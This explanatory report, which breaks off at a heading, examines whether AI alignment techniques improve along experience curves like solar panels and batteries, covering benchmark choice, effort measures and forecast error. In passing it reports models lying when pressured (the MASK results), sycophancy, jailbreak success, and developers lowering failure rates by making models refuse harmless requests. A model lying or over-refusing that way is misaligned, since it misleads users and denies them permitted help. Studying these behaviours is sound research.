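# Do alignment techniques follow experience curves the way energy technologies do?

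## What an experience curve is and what it would mean for alignment

An experience curve relates the cost of making something to the total amount made so far. Each time that total doubles, the cost falls by roughly the same percentage. Engineers and economists have found this pattern in aircraft, ships, semiconductors, solar panels and batteries, and companies and governments use it to estimate a technology's future cost. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, without causing harm. Alignment work has also accumulated, but no established body of research has fitted experience curves to its methods, so it is an open question whether they improve as regularly as energy technologies do.

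### Wright's law

The usual starting point is a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of each airframe against its place in the production sequence. The cost fell steeply at first and then more gently, and the points lay close to a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another. Wright attributed the falling cost to workers getting better at the job, fewer interruptions from design changes, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work.

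Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, traces learning curves for individual people to the start of the twentieth century, and notes that military planners were applying something similar to whole organisations at least a decade before Wright's paper. Wright avoided the phrase "learning curve", but later writers used it, along with "experience curve" and "progress function", and many now say "Wright's law".

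In symbols, the law is

c = c₀ · x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the latest one, c₀ is the cost of the first, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a typical case: with b at about 0.32, the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th, a learning rate of 20%. (Some authors put the minus sign inside b. In *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, b is negative and the learning rate is 1 − 2^b, which comes to the same thing.)

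Each doubling of cumulative production takes as much new production as everything that came before it, so each equal percentage cut in cost takes more production than the last. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes about nine times the starting cumulative production, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 1,300 times.

Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The first five production aircraft, in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Fitting Wright's formula gives b = 0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours per doubling of cumulative output. But monthly output rose along with cumulative output for most of the war, so the fit cannot readily separate the effect of learning from the effect of running a bigger plant. When Boeing wound the programme down, hours per aircraft rose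 to 21,357 by December 1944, even though cumulative output was still growing.

McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation for the straight line that doesn't depend on factories. Suppose an engineer improves a single part by trial and error. Each new design has a cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the engineer keeps it only if it is cheaper than the current one. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new design is cheaper is also c, and a cheaper design halves the cost on average. Each success therefore brings the same proportional gain on average, but successes get rarer as the cost falls. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), which soon approaches a power law with a learning rate of 50%.

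Real designs improve more slowly because their parts depend on one another. If a change to one part alters the cost of d parts in all, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any single part, b drops to 1/(γd). With γd = 3, the learning rate is about 20%, close to the typical figure. The model measures experience in attempts at innovation, whereas Wright counted finished aircraft, so it suits a research field rather well. It assumes that engineers can always discard a change that makes things worse, and that the goal stays the same while they search. Both assumptions look less likely to hold for AI safety than for aircraft.

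### The solar and battery records

Solar modules have one of the longest records. The German engineering association VDMA compiles an annual roadmap with 38 manufacturers, suppliers, research institutes and consultants. The latest edition, ITRPV (2026), gives a learning rate of 26.0% for 1976 to 2025, up from 25.8% in the previous edition and 24.9% in the one before. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts of modules. The average price was then $0.09 per watt, about a cent higher than a year earlier, after a steep drop in 2023 and 2024.

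Prices follow the line closely over fifty years, but much less closely over ten. Market swings pushed them well away from it between 2003 and 2012, and an analyst with data from only those years could easily have estimated a very different slope. Wright's law is also about costs, while the line tracks prices, which include the effects of profit margins and gluts. Analysts mostly use prices because companies rarely publish their costs.

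The battery record took more work to establish. Earlier published learning rates for lithium-ion cells ranged from 14% to 30%, and simple extrapolations from the underlying price series gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) traced the series back to their original sources, adjusted them for inflation and currency, and separated cylindrical cells from the rest. For 1992 to 2016, they found learning rates of 20% per doubling for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. Prices had fallen about 97% since the first commercial cells in 1991.

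Our World in Data finds a similar rate, 18.9%, with cumulative capacity growing from 0.13 megawatt-hours in 1991 to 78,000 in 2016. That is about 19 doublings, a long range over which to see a trend. A research field that has grown from ten researcher-years of accumulated work to ten thousand has doubled only about ten times.

The average battery pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up 5%. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, describes this as only the second annual rise since the research firm BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Evelina Stoikou, who heads battery supply chain research at BloombergNEF, told Kothari that policy shocks and shortages typically don't alter the path of prices over five or ten years. She still expects prices to fall, though more gradually. One bad year has little effect on a trend this long, but it could change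 the conclusion in a field with six years of data.

Ziegler and Trancik also report a figure that bears more directly on alignment. When they replaced cumulative production with cumulative patent filings, a rough count of inventive effort, the price of batteries fell 40% per doubling. This rate is higher because patent filings doubled fewer times than production did over the same fall in price. A learning rate depends on what the analyst counts, so solar's 26% per doubling of gigawatts is not a benchmark for a rate per doubling of research papers.

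A deeper difficulty is that the same prices also fit a time trend, sometimes called the generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of effort. Lithium-ion cells got 13% cheaper per year and, over the same period, 20% cheaper per doubling of cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows why this keeps happening. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, a constant percentage fall per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year, so the two rules make identical predictions.

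The yearly trend and Wright's law give different forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that solar module costs have fallen about 12% a year since 1990, and judge that the two rules have predicted about equally well so far. They forecast solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the yearly trend continues, and at $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for how much solar the world builds. The slowdown may already have begun. According to ITRPV, shipments were 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025. If they stayed at that level, cumulative shipments would take four and a half years to double and another nine to double again.

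Choosing between the rules also means choosing an explanation for why costs fall. If experience drives costs down, buying more panels makes panels cheaper. But Lafond and colleagues point out that causation can also run the other way, since cheaper products sell more, and they cite work on fields where costs fell exponentially although inventive output did not grow exponentially. Someone who funds alignment research in the hope of speeding it up is assuming that experience causes progress. Solar panels and batteries are also famous because they got cheap, and not every technology does. The cost of installing wind turbines, for example, has not fallen in almost three decades.

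### What would improve, in alignment

Applying Wright's formula to alignment requires replacing cost with a failure rate and production with cumulative effort. Cumulative effort means all the work people have put into a method up to a given date, whether measured in researcher-years, papers, money or computing. What counts as a failure differs among the three main families of methods.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. The input might be a photograph with a few pixels altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, or a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Better robustness would mean that a smaller share of attacks succeed, or that each success takes the attacker more time and money.

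In scalable oversight, a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judges the work of a more capable system. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who could not have answered it alone. Progress would mean fewer wrong verdicts at a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, or the same accuracy at a wider gap.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. A researcher might look for the part of a network that produces a false statement, then alter that part to check whether the behaviour changes. Interpretability would be improving if its explanations predicted behaviour correctly more often, or covered more of the model for the same labour.

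All three lack the fixed unit that solar power has, since a watt in 2025 is the same as a watt in 1976. Safeguards face different attacks in 2026 than they did in 2020 because attackers learn too, and the models that supervisors must judge and researchers must explain keep getting more capable. A constant failure rate could therefore hide a lot of progress in method, and a falling one may only mean that nobody has tried a hard enough test.

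### Training curves and scaling laws

Machine learning shares some terms with the study of experience curves but uses them differently. Practitioners often use "learning curve" to mean a training curve, which tracks one model's error over hours or months of training. They use "learning rate" for a number that controls how far the training algorithm adjusts the model at each step, whereas in Wright's law the term means the percentage fall per doubling.

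A scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power, data or size that went into training it. Researchers measure one by keeping the training recipe much the same and adding computing power, whereas an experience curve follows a whole field over years as people replace the recipes. The two are easy to mistake for each other because scaling laws are often power laws too, so both look straight on logarithmic axes.

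Suppose a company releases a new model and jailbreaks succeed half as often as on the old one. The gain comes from scaling if the company used the same safeguards on a bigger model, and from experience if researchers found a better safeguard for a model of the same size. Usually both change at once, so an analyst who credits the whole gain to safety research will overstate what that research achieved and may expect too much from the next million dollars spent on it.

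### Why a regular rate would matter

The first question is whether safety progress bears any regular relation to safety effort. A planner could use the answer to estimate how long a given improvement would take. Suppose a safeguard fails on 10% of attacks and a government wants 1%. If cumulative effort doubles every two years, reaching that target would take about 21 years at a 20% learning rate, or about 15 at solar's 26%. If funders could make effort double every year, both waits would halve. If the failure rate instead fell 12% a year regardless of effort, the wait would be 18 years and extra money would not shorten it. Each method may also have a floor below which more effort cannot reduce its failure rate. If that floor were 3%, the government would need to fund a different method to reach 1%.

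Planners have to set budgets now, with short records and disputed measures, and they mostly rely on expert judgement. That raises the other question of whether experts expect AI systems to become powerful later than they do and safety methods to mature sooner than they do. These two errors would compound. A panel might expect adequate safeguards in 2030 and the systems that need them in 2032. If the safeguards take two years longer than expected and the systems come two years sooner, the systems will arrive in 2030, two years before the safeguards.

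## Choosing a measure of progress and a measure of effort

Estimating a learning rate requires two series of numbers, one for failures and one for effort. Wright could count labour and finished aircraft with little dispute, but an alignment analyst must choose among dozens of safety tests and at least five ways of counting work. Depending on the choice, the same history can produce a steep curve, a shallow one or no curve at all.

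### What a usable measure needs

The test has to stay the same from the first measurement to the last, but AI tests stop registering improvement as models get better. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and dropped four of the benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried a well-known role-play jailbreak on 22 models. Eleven of them refused every request, so further improvements to their safeguards could not raise their scores. The usual remedy is a harder test, but switching tests breaks the series unless someone runs the old and new versions on the same models and links the results.

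The measure also needs a true zero for percentage changes to be meaningful. A failure rate that falls from 10% to 5% has halved, and so has one that falls from 2% to 1%. Written as success rates, the same two gains are 90% to 95% and 98% to 99%, and they no longer look equal. Some scores have no meaningful zero. In the R-Judge test, for example, a model labels records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the headline score runs from 0 to 1. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, and Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower.

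Measured failure rates can also have a floor, caused by wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or graders' mistakes. Ambiguous pictures, for example, set a floor for image classifiers. Suppose a method starts with a 10% failure rate and a 3% floor, and each doubling of research effort halves the part above the floor. The measured rate then drops from 10% to 6.5%, 4.75% and 3.9%, which are falls of 35%, 27% and 18%, so a steady learning rate of 50% looks like diminishing returns. An analyst who knows the floor can subtract it before calculating the learning rate.

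Finally, the attacks or tasks should be equally hard over the whole period. An analyst can use a fixed list of attacks, which is easy to repeat, but developers gradually learn to block those attacks. Or the analyst can fix the attacker's budget and let the attacker start a new search for weak points in each model. The second approach is better, but real attackers don't keep to a fixed budget, so a falling failure rate may not mean that users are safer.

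### Four candidates

The failure rate comes closest to meeting these needs. It has a true zero, and it works for jailbreaks, wrong verdicts and wrong explanations. But a developer can lower it just by making a model refuse more. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a test that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks in several steps, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the safest by this score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

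The performance loss and needless refusals that safeguards cause are better measured alongside the failure rate than on their own, because a model with no safeguards would have neither. An analyst could track the failure rate only among safeguards that wrongly refuse no more than, say, 1% of harmless requests, so that any fall would reflect a real gain and not just extra caution.

Attacker hours, the time someone needs to break a safeguard, have a true zero and no upper limit. They can keep rising after a fixed list of attacks has stopped working, which makes them an attractive measure for strong safeguards that take experts many hours to defeat. But an hour is not a constant unit, because attackers differ in skill, they share tricks, and AI tools can do more of the searching for them every year.

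Supervision accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the natural measure for oversight. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the error rate starts at 50% rather than 100%. Keeping the participants the same is the harder problem. If researchers use a newer model as the judge each year, accuracy will probably rise even if the oversight method doesn't change.

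### Safety tests that track general ability

Smarter judges are one case of a wider problem that *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined across the field. The title refers to misrepresenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They put the results of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models in the study, that combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82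 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. They treat anything below 0.4 as low.

The table gives a selection of their results. A higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
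| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreak text found by automated search | −0.28 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
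| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

They estimated that around half of the benchmarks largely reflected general capability. Training computation alone predicted the TruthfulQA ranking about as well as the capability score did, with a correlation of 0.83.

The way a test measures a property can matter as much as the property. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. Another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same questions. Ren and colleagues explain the gap with some algebra. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of

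(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as p approaches 1, so a model that knows more gets a better Brier score even if its confidence is no better judged.

The image results are relevant to the choice between a fixed list of attacks and a fixed budget. They suggest that a fixed collection can become an ordinary test of ability as models improve. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. Projected gradient descent is an attack that computes small changes to an image, within a set limit, to fool the model under test. Resistance to it had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy.

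*Safetywashing* is limited because it compares models, mostly at one moment, and does not follow any method over time. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would explain some of the correlation between safety scores and capability. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Desai and colleagues later found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, so averaging them into one "safety index" would be a poor basis for a curve. Bias benchmarks were among the least consistent. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Like *Safetywashing*, they also found that several kinds of safety benchmark were more closely related to capability than to one another. These patterns held for models from before and after October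 2024.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can change with the models tested and the scoring method, so an analyst can't look it up once and rely on it for ten years of data. Wang and colleagues compared scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with the share of harmless R-Judge records that each model recognised as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across 20. When they scored the same answers with a measure that also credits recognising unsafe records, the correlation across the 20 models was 0.71.

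A test can separate safety from capability, as *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does for honesty. It put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, and then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed. The model lied if its statement contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The automated grading agreed with human labels on only 86% of 150 checked examples, so MASK would be hard to use for measuring very low rates of lying. Still, the results show that a safety measure need not rise with capability.

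### How capability can fake a learning curve

Suppose the error rate on a safety benchmark falls 20% a year, entirely because companies train bigger models, while cumulative safety research grows 21% a year. An analyst who plots one against the other on logarithmic axes will find a straight line and a learning rate of 56%, far higher than solar's, even though safety research did nothing to reduce the error rate.

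More data of the same kind would not help, because capability and safety effort both grow year after year. The mistake can also make safety research look less effective than it is. On a benchmark where more capable models do worse, such as one for sycophancy, good research may only keep the failure rate from rising, and the analyst will conclude that the research achieved nothing.

A better approach is to use the same base model throughout. An analyst could take safety methods published in 2021, 2023 and 2025, apply each to that model, and run the same attacks on all three versions. The gains would then come from the methods. This approach also has a drawback, since some newer methods rely on abilities that only newer models have, and testing them on an old base model would understate their benefits. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers stop using such controls over time. Early work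 on robustness to corrupted images adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers went back to raw scores. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks with the control built in.

A model that stops repeating medical myths is better for its users even if the improvement came from greater general capability. But a funder can't use a benchmark that mostly tracks capability to estimate what another thousand researcher-years of safety work would achieve. *Safetywashing* argues that if scaling will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

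### What to count as effort

Researcher-years are the obvious unit of effort, because people do the work and we can try to estimate how much time they spend on it. But this measure gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist, and it excludes work that AI systems do. Papers are easier to count, but authors can split one result into three, and a paper that anyone can draft with AI in a week doesn't represent the same effort as one from 2018. Spending includes salaries, equipment and computing, but companies seldom publish a safety budget, and rising salaries can look like rising effort. Computing matters for experiments on large models but hardly at all for theory. Deployment, measured in users or conversations, captures what developers learn from real-world failures.

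These units grow at different speeds, so the learning rate depends on which one is used, as it did with battery production and patents. For example, the same 10% annual fall in a failure rate would give a learning rate of 32% if cumulative researcher-years grow 21% a year, 16% if cumulative papers grow 50% a year, and 5% if the computing used for safety experiments doubles every six months.

Measured effort also depends on what counts as safety work. Ren and colleagues complain that research often gets the label because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, when the same paper by other authors would pass for ordinary capability work. If the label becomes fashionable, measured effort rises even if no more safety research is done.

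An analyst doesn't have to choose only one unit. Energy economists face a similar problem, since laboratory research and factory experience both make panels cheaper, and some of them fit a two-factor curve:

c = c₀ · x^(−b) · k^(−a)

Here x is cumulative production or deployment, and k is accumulated research, often with older work discounted as it goes out of date. Economists call the cost reduction from deployment learning by doing, and the reduction from research learning by searching. Doubling x with k fixed cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), and doubling k with x fixed cuts it by 1 − 2^(−a).

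Alignment techniques probably improve in both ways. Researchers invent the methods, and users show where they break. One of the jailbreak collections that Ren and colleagues used contained 1,405 templates people had written in the wild. But attackers also learn from deployment. If nobody updates a safeguard, b could even be negative, meaning that each doubling of use brings more failures.

The effects of deployment and research are hard to separate. Suppose failures fall 12% a year, deployment doubles every year and research doubles every 3.6 years. The record then fits equally well with a learning rate of 12% per doubling of deployment and no effect from research, 37% per doubling of research and no effect from deployment, or any number of mixtures. Only a period when one factor grew without the other can separate their effects, such as the years when academics studied a method that no company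 had yet deployed. Without such a period, the two rates from a two-factor curve are nearly meaningless, even if they look precise.

### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that technical AI safety research had about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents in total. About 500 more people worked on governance, policy and advocacy.

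Going from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, but the curve that McAleese fitted to 2010–2025 gives 21%. One reason is that the model assigns each organisation its current staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in 2010. This inflates the early counts and makes later growth look slower. In the 2022 model, organisations started small and added staff steadily, which gave 28%. The fitted curve also covers a long period of slow growth before 2020. Some of the apparent doubling comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

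The list covers only organisations and teams that focus on safety, so it misses researchers elsewhere who spend part of their time on it. McAleese accepts that there could be a lot of them. The company figures, such as 40 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI, are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years and inferred that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher.

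Miscounting researchers may matter less for fitting a curve than it seems. If the true number is always twice the listed one, every point shifts by the same distance along the logarithmic axis and the learning rate stays the same. Errors that change in proportion over time distort the learning rate, particularly errors in the early counts. McAleese's model gives about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Suppose total effort to date rose from 300 researcher-years in 2015 to 3,200 in 2025, and failures halved over that period. The learning rate would be 18%, or 16% if the 2015 total was really 200.

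A curve for a single method needs a measure of effort on that method. The list is much weaker for this purpose because it gives each organisation only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's people therefore count as working on interpretability, a third of the 122 in that category. Adversarial robustness and scalable oversight have no category of their own and mostly fall under "miscellaneous".

No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist. The best sign of recent growth is the number of people in training. AI safety research fellowships were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the field's entire 2025 headcount, including governance and advocacy. Many of these fellows are junior, though, and organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise them. It is unclear how many will find full-time work in the field.

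### How long a tenfold improvement would take

If headcount has grown 21% a year for a long time, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, and doubles about every 3.6 years. We can then convert a learning rate into a waiting time. If each doubling cuts failures by 20%, reducing them to a tenth takes 10.3 doublings, or a little over 37 years. If each doubling cuts them by 50%, it takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 years.

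The 37-year figure assumes that effort multiplies almost 1,300 times. At a steady 21% a year, 600 researchers would become about 770,000, so a field with a 20% learning rate would probably run out of people before it reached the target. With a 50% learning rate, it would need about 6,000 researchers, roughly the size of a large company's research division.

The next table illustrates the effect of changes in growth and is not a forecast. It starts with 604 researchers in 2025 and about 3,200 researcher-years of past work, the total implied by steady growth of 21% a year. It assumes that Wright's law holds with no floor.

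| Yearly research effort after 2025 | Years to a tenfold fall, at 20% per doubling | At 50% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 6,700 | 47 |
| Grows 21% a year | 37 | 12 |
| Doubles at once, then grows 21% a year | 34 | 9 |
| Rises tenfold at once, then grows 21% a year | 25 | 3 |
| Grows 50% a year | 19 | 7 |
| Doubles every year | 12 | 5 |

At the lower learning rate, sustained growth saves more time than a one-off expansion. Hiring ten times as many people overnight saves 12 years, while raising annual growth from 21% to 50% saves 18. At the higher rate, the one-off expansion saves more time, because the whole job needs only about 28,000 more researcher-years and a big enough team can do that quickly. A funder therefore needs to know the learning rate to decide whether to spend the money now or build up training programmes.

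Hiring can't double the research workforce every year for long, but adding AI systems that do research might. If AI did as much alignment research as all the humans in the first year and kept growing, the bottom row would apply. This assumes that a year of AI work reduces failures as much as a year of human work. It might not, because thousands of copies of one model may try the same few ideas, and experiments still need computing power and time. The same systems would also speed up capability research, so safety methods would have to work on stronger models sooner.

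### Steam engines and the Apollo programme

We can also judge how far alignment has to go by comparing it with finished engineering efforts. In an early 2026 essay, an alignment researcher estimates that steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work between 1700 and 1900, and that rocketry up to and including the Apollo moon landings took 3.3 to 3.7 million. The estimate for AI safety and alignment since 2001 is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. The author thinks alignment looks harder than steam safety and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that it is 10% to 20% done.

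From a starting total of 10,000 person-years, a steam-sized problem would need at most 1.6 more doublings, or about six years at 21% annual growth. An Apollo-sized problem would need 8.5 doublings, or 31 years. The author's own guess implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which would take 8 to 12 years to reach.

The estimates are unreliable because the author got them by asking language models to work them out, and for alignment two of the models gave ranges that did not overlap. The estimates also cover different kinds of work. The steam figure includes only safety work, mostly by boiler inspectors, who enforced known rules more than they discovered new ones, while the Apollo figure includes everything from the rocket equation to the launch pad. People also solved both of those problems, and alignment may not be solved.

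We could infer little about the learning rate even from accurate totals. Boiler explosions could have fallen by the same percentage with every doubling of effort, or stayed level for a century and then dropped once engineers understood pressure and metal fatigue. Both histories could end in 1900 at 30,000 person-years, but the data available halfway through would have justified very different forecasts.

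## Fitting the curve and testing whether it predicts

Analysts usually plot each year's failure rate against the total effort up to that year on logarithmic axes, then draw the best straight line. The line can look convincing even if the effort did nothing to reduce failures. Lafond and colleagues used a different fitting method that also gives each forecast a margin of error, and they tested those margins on cost records for 51 products and technologies.

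### Fitting six points

An invented record shows how the method works. Suppose researchers test a safeguard once a year for six years, always in the same way.

| Year | Cumulative researcher-years | Failure rate | Change in log effort (X) | Change in log failure rate (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40% | | |
| 2 | 130 | 36% | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 160 | 25% | 0.21 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 210 | 19% | 0.27 | −0.27 |
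| 5 | 260 | 18% | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 330 | 15% | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Each entry in the last two columns is the natural logarithm of that year's figure minus the natural logarithm of the previous year's. Under Wright's law, each Y should equal −b times the X beside it, plus some noise.

Next, find the line that best fits the five pairs, and make it pass through the origin, because under Wright's law a year with no new effort should bring no improvement. The exponent is

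b = −ΣXY / ΣX²

which comes to 0.81 here, a learning rate of 43%.

The noise is whatever the line leaves unexplained. With m changes in the record, its variance is

σ² = Σ(Y + bX)² / (m − 1)

and σ is 0.13. In a typical year, then, the failure rate ends up about 13% above or below where the curve would have put it.

The forecast multiplies the latest test result by (future effort ÷ present effort)^(−b). Cumulative effort in the table grew about 27% a year. If that growth continues, the failure rate should fall from 15% to 5.7% in five years and 2.2% in ten.

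An ordinary straight-line fit to the same six points gives almost the same learning rate, 45%. But it accounts for 96% of the variation and puts the rate between 35% and 54% with 95% confidence, while the differenced version can only put it between 9% and 64%. The ordinary fit assumes that each year's deviation is a one-off and the failure rate springs back to the line. Differencing assumes that surprises last, so that if someone finds a better attack this year, failures stay higher from then on. (If most of the wobble came from testing on too few examples, the deviations wouldn't last and the narrower range would be nearer the truth.)

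Lafond and colleagues chose differencing partly because the ordinary fit showed a standard warning sign of a spurious relationship in about half of their records. They acknowledge that differencing doesn't solve the problem. A line through the origin has no separate term for a steady fall in cost, so any such fall counts as an effect of experience.

Before fitting the curve, the analyst also has to estimate how much experience came before the record began, because records rarely start with the first unit made. Lafond and colleagues assume that output had always grown at the rate seen in the record, so the earlier total equals the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. A field that spent 20 researcher-years in its first recorded year and grew 21% a year would therefore start with about 95 researcher-years of earlier experience.

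### How wrong the forecast is likely to be

If effort keeps growing at the same steady rate as in the past, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, b. That error matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

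Six yearly tests give five changes, so m = 5. For a forecast five years ahead, the variance is σ²(5 + 25/5) = 10σ², for a standard error of about 3.2σ. For ten years ahead, it is σ²(10 + 100/5) = 30σ², or about 5.5σ. With five tests and four changes, the standard errors are 3.4σ and 5.9σ. Even with forty changes, about as many as solar has, they would be 2.4σ and 3.5σ, because more past data doesn't reduce the variance from future shocks.

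These figures assume that the analyst knows σ, but σ is estimated from the same few points. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which derived the formula for the time trend, shows that estimating σ multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The error doubles for m = 5 and triples for m = 4. With only three changes (m = 3), it is infinite.

The invented safeguard's failure rate is 15% today. After allowing for the uncertainty in σ, the 95% range for that rate is about 1.8% to 18% in five years and 0.3% to 16% in ten. Ten years without progress therefore can't be ruled out, even though the failure rate fell in every year of the record and the learning rate is well above solar's.

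The record is also probably less noisy than most. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.17 for a technology improving as quickly as this safeguard.

A funder's main question is usually what would happen if effort grew faster than it has so far, and the formula gives a larger standard error in that case. If effort grows by about 61% a year instead of 27%, the annual increase in log effort doubles, the slope part of the variance quadruples, and the standard error at five years rises from 3.2σ to 5σ.

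### What the hindcasts found

A hindcast is a forecast made from past data only and then compared with what happened next. Lafond and colleagues fitted the curve to six consecutive years of a record, forecast every later year they could, up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. They used the true later production, which a real forecast would also have to estimate, so they were testing only the curve.

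The 51 records cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods and food. A large share are chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. The forecast errors were about as big as the theory predicted, once Lafond and colleagues allowed each year's unexpected change to carry over slightly into the next. The error bars were therefore the right width, but forecasts based on six years of data were often not close.

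Farmer and Lafond tested the time trend the same way, using 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts. They needed a stronger carry-over to match the results. Without it, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. Errors shrank as they lengthened the window from four changes to 16, as expected if each technology improves at a stable rate. But in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

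The choice of technologies may make these results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. Those dropped included crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The 51 that Lafond and colleagues used come from the remaining 53, so the hindcasts show how well the method works on a technology that improves. For a new safety method, we also want to find out whether it will improve at all.

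*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares Wright's law and the time trend with four other laws, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. The other four are Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on annual production alone (economies of scale), one that combines annual and cumulative production, and one that combines cumulative production and time.

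Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. Annual production alone did worse at short horizons, and the mixture of annual and cumulative production did worse at long ones. The mixture of experience and time fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They attribute the errors to overfitting, because the extra parameter lets the model fit noise. An alignment analyst with six data points will be tempted to add terms for model size, attacker skill and other factors, and should expect the same problem. The differences among the remaining laws were only about a tenth as large as the differences among technologies, so the choice of technology matters much more than the choice of law.

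### Why effort and time look the same

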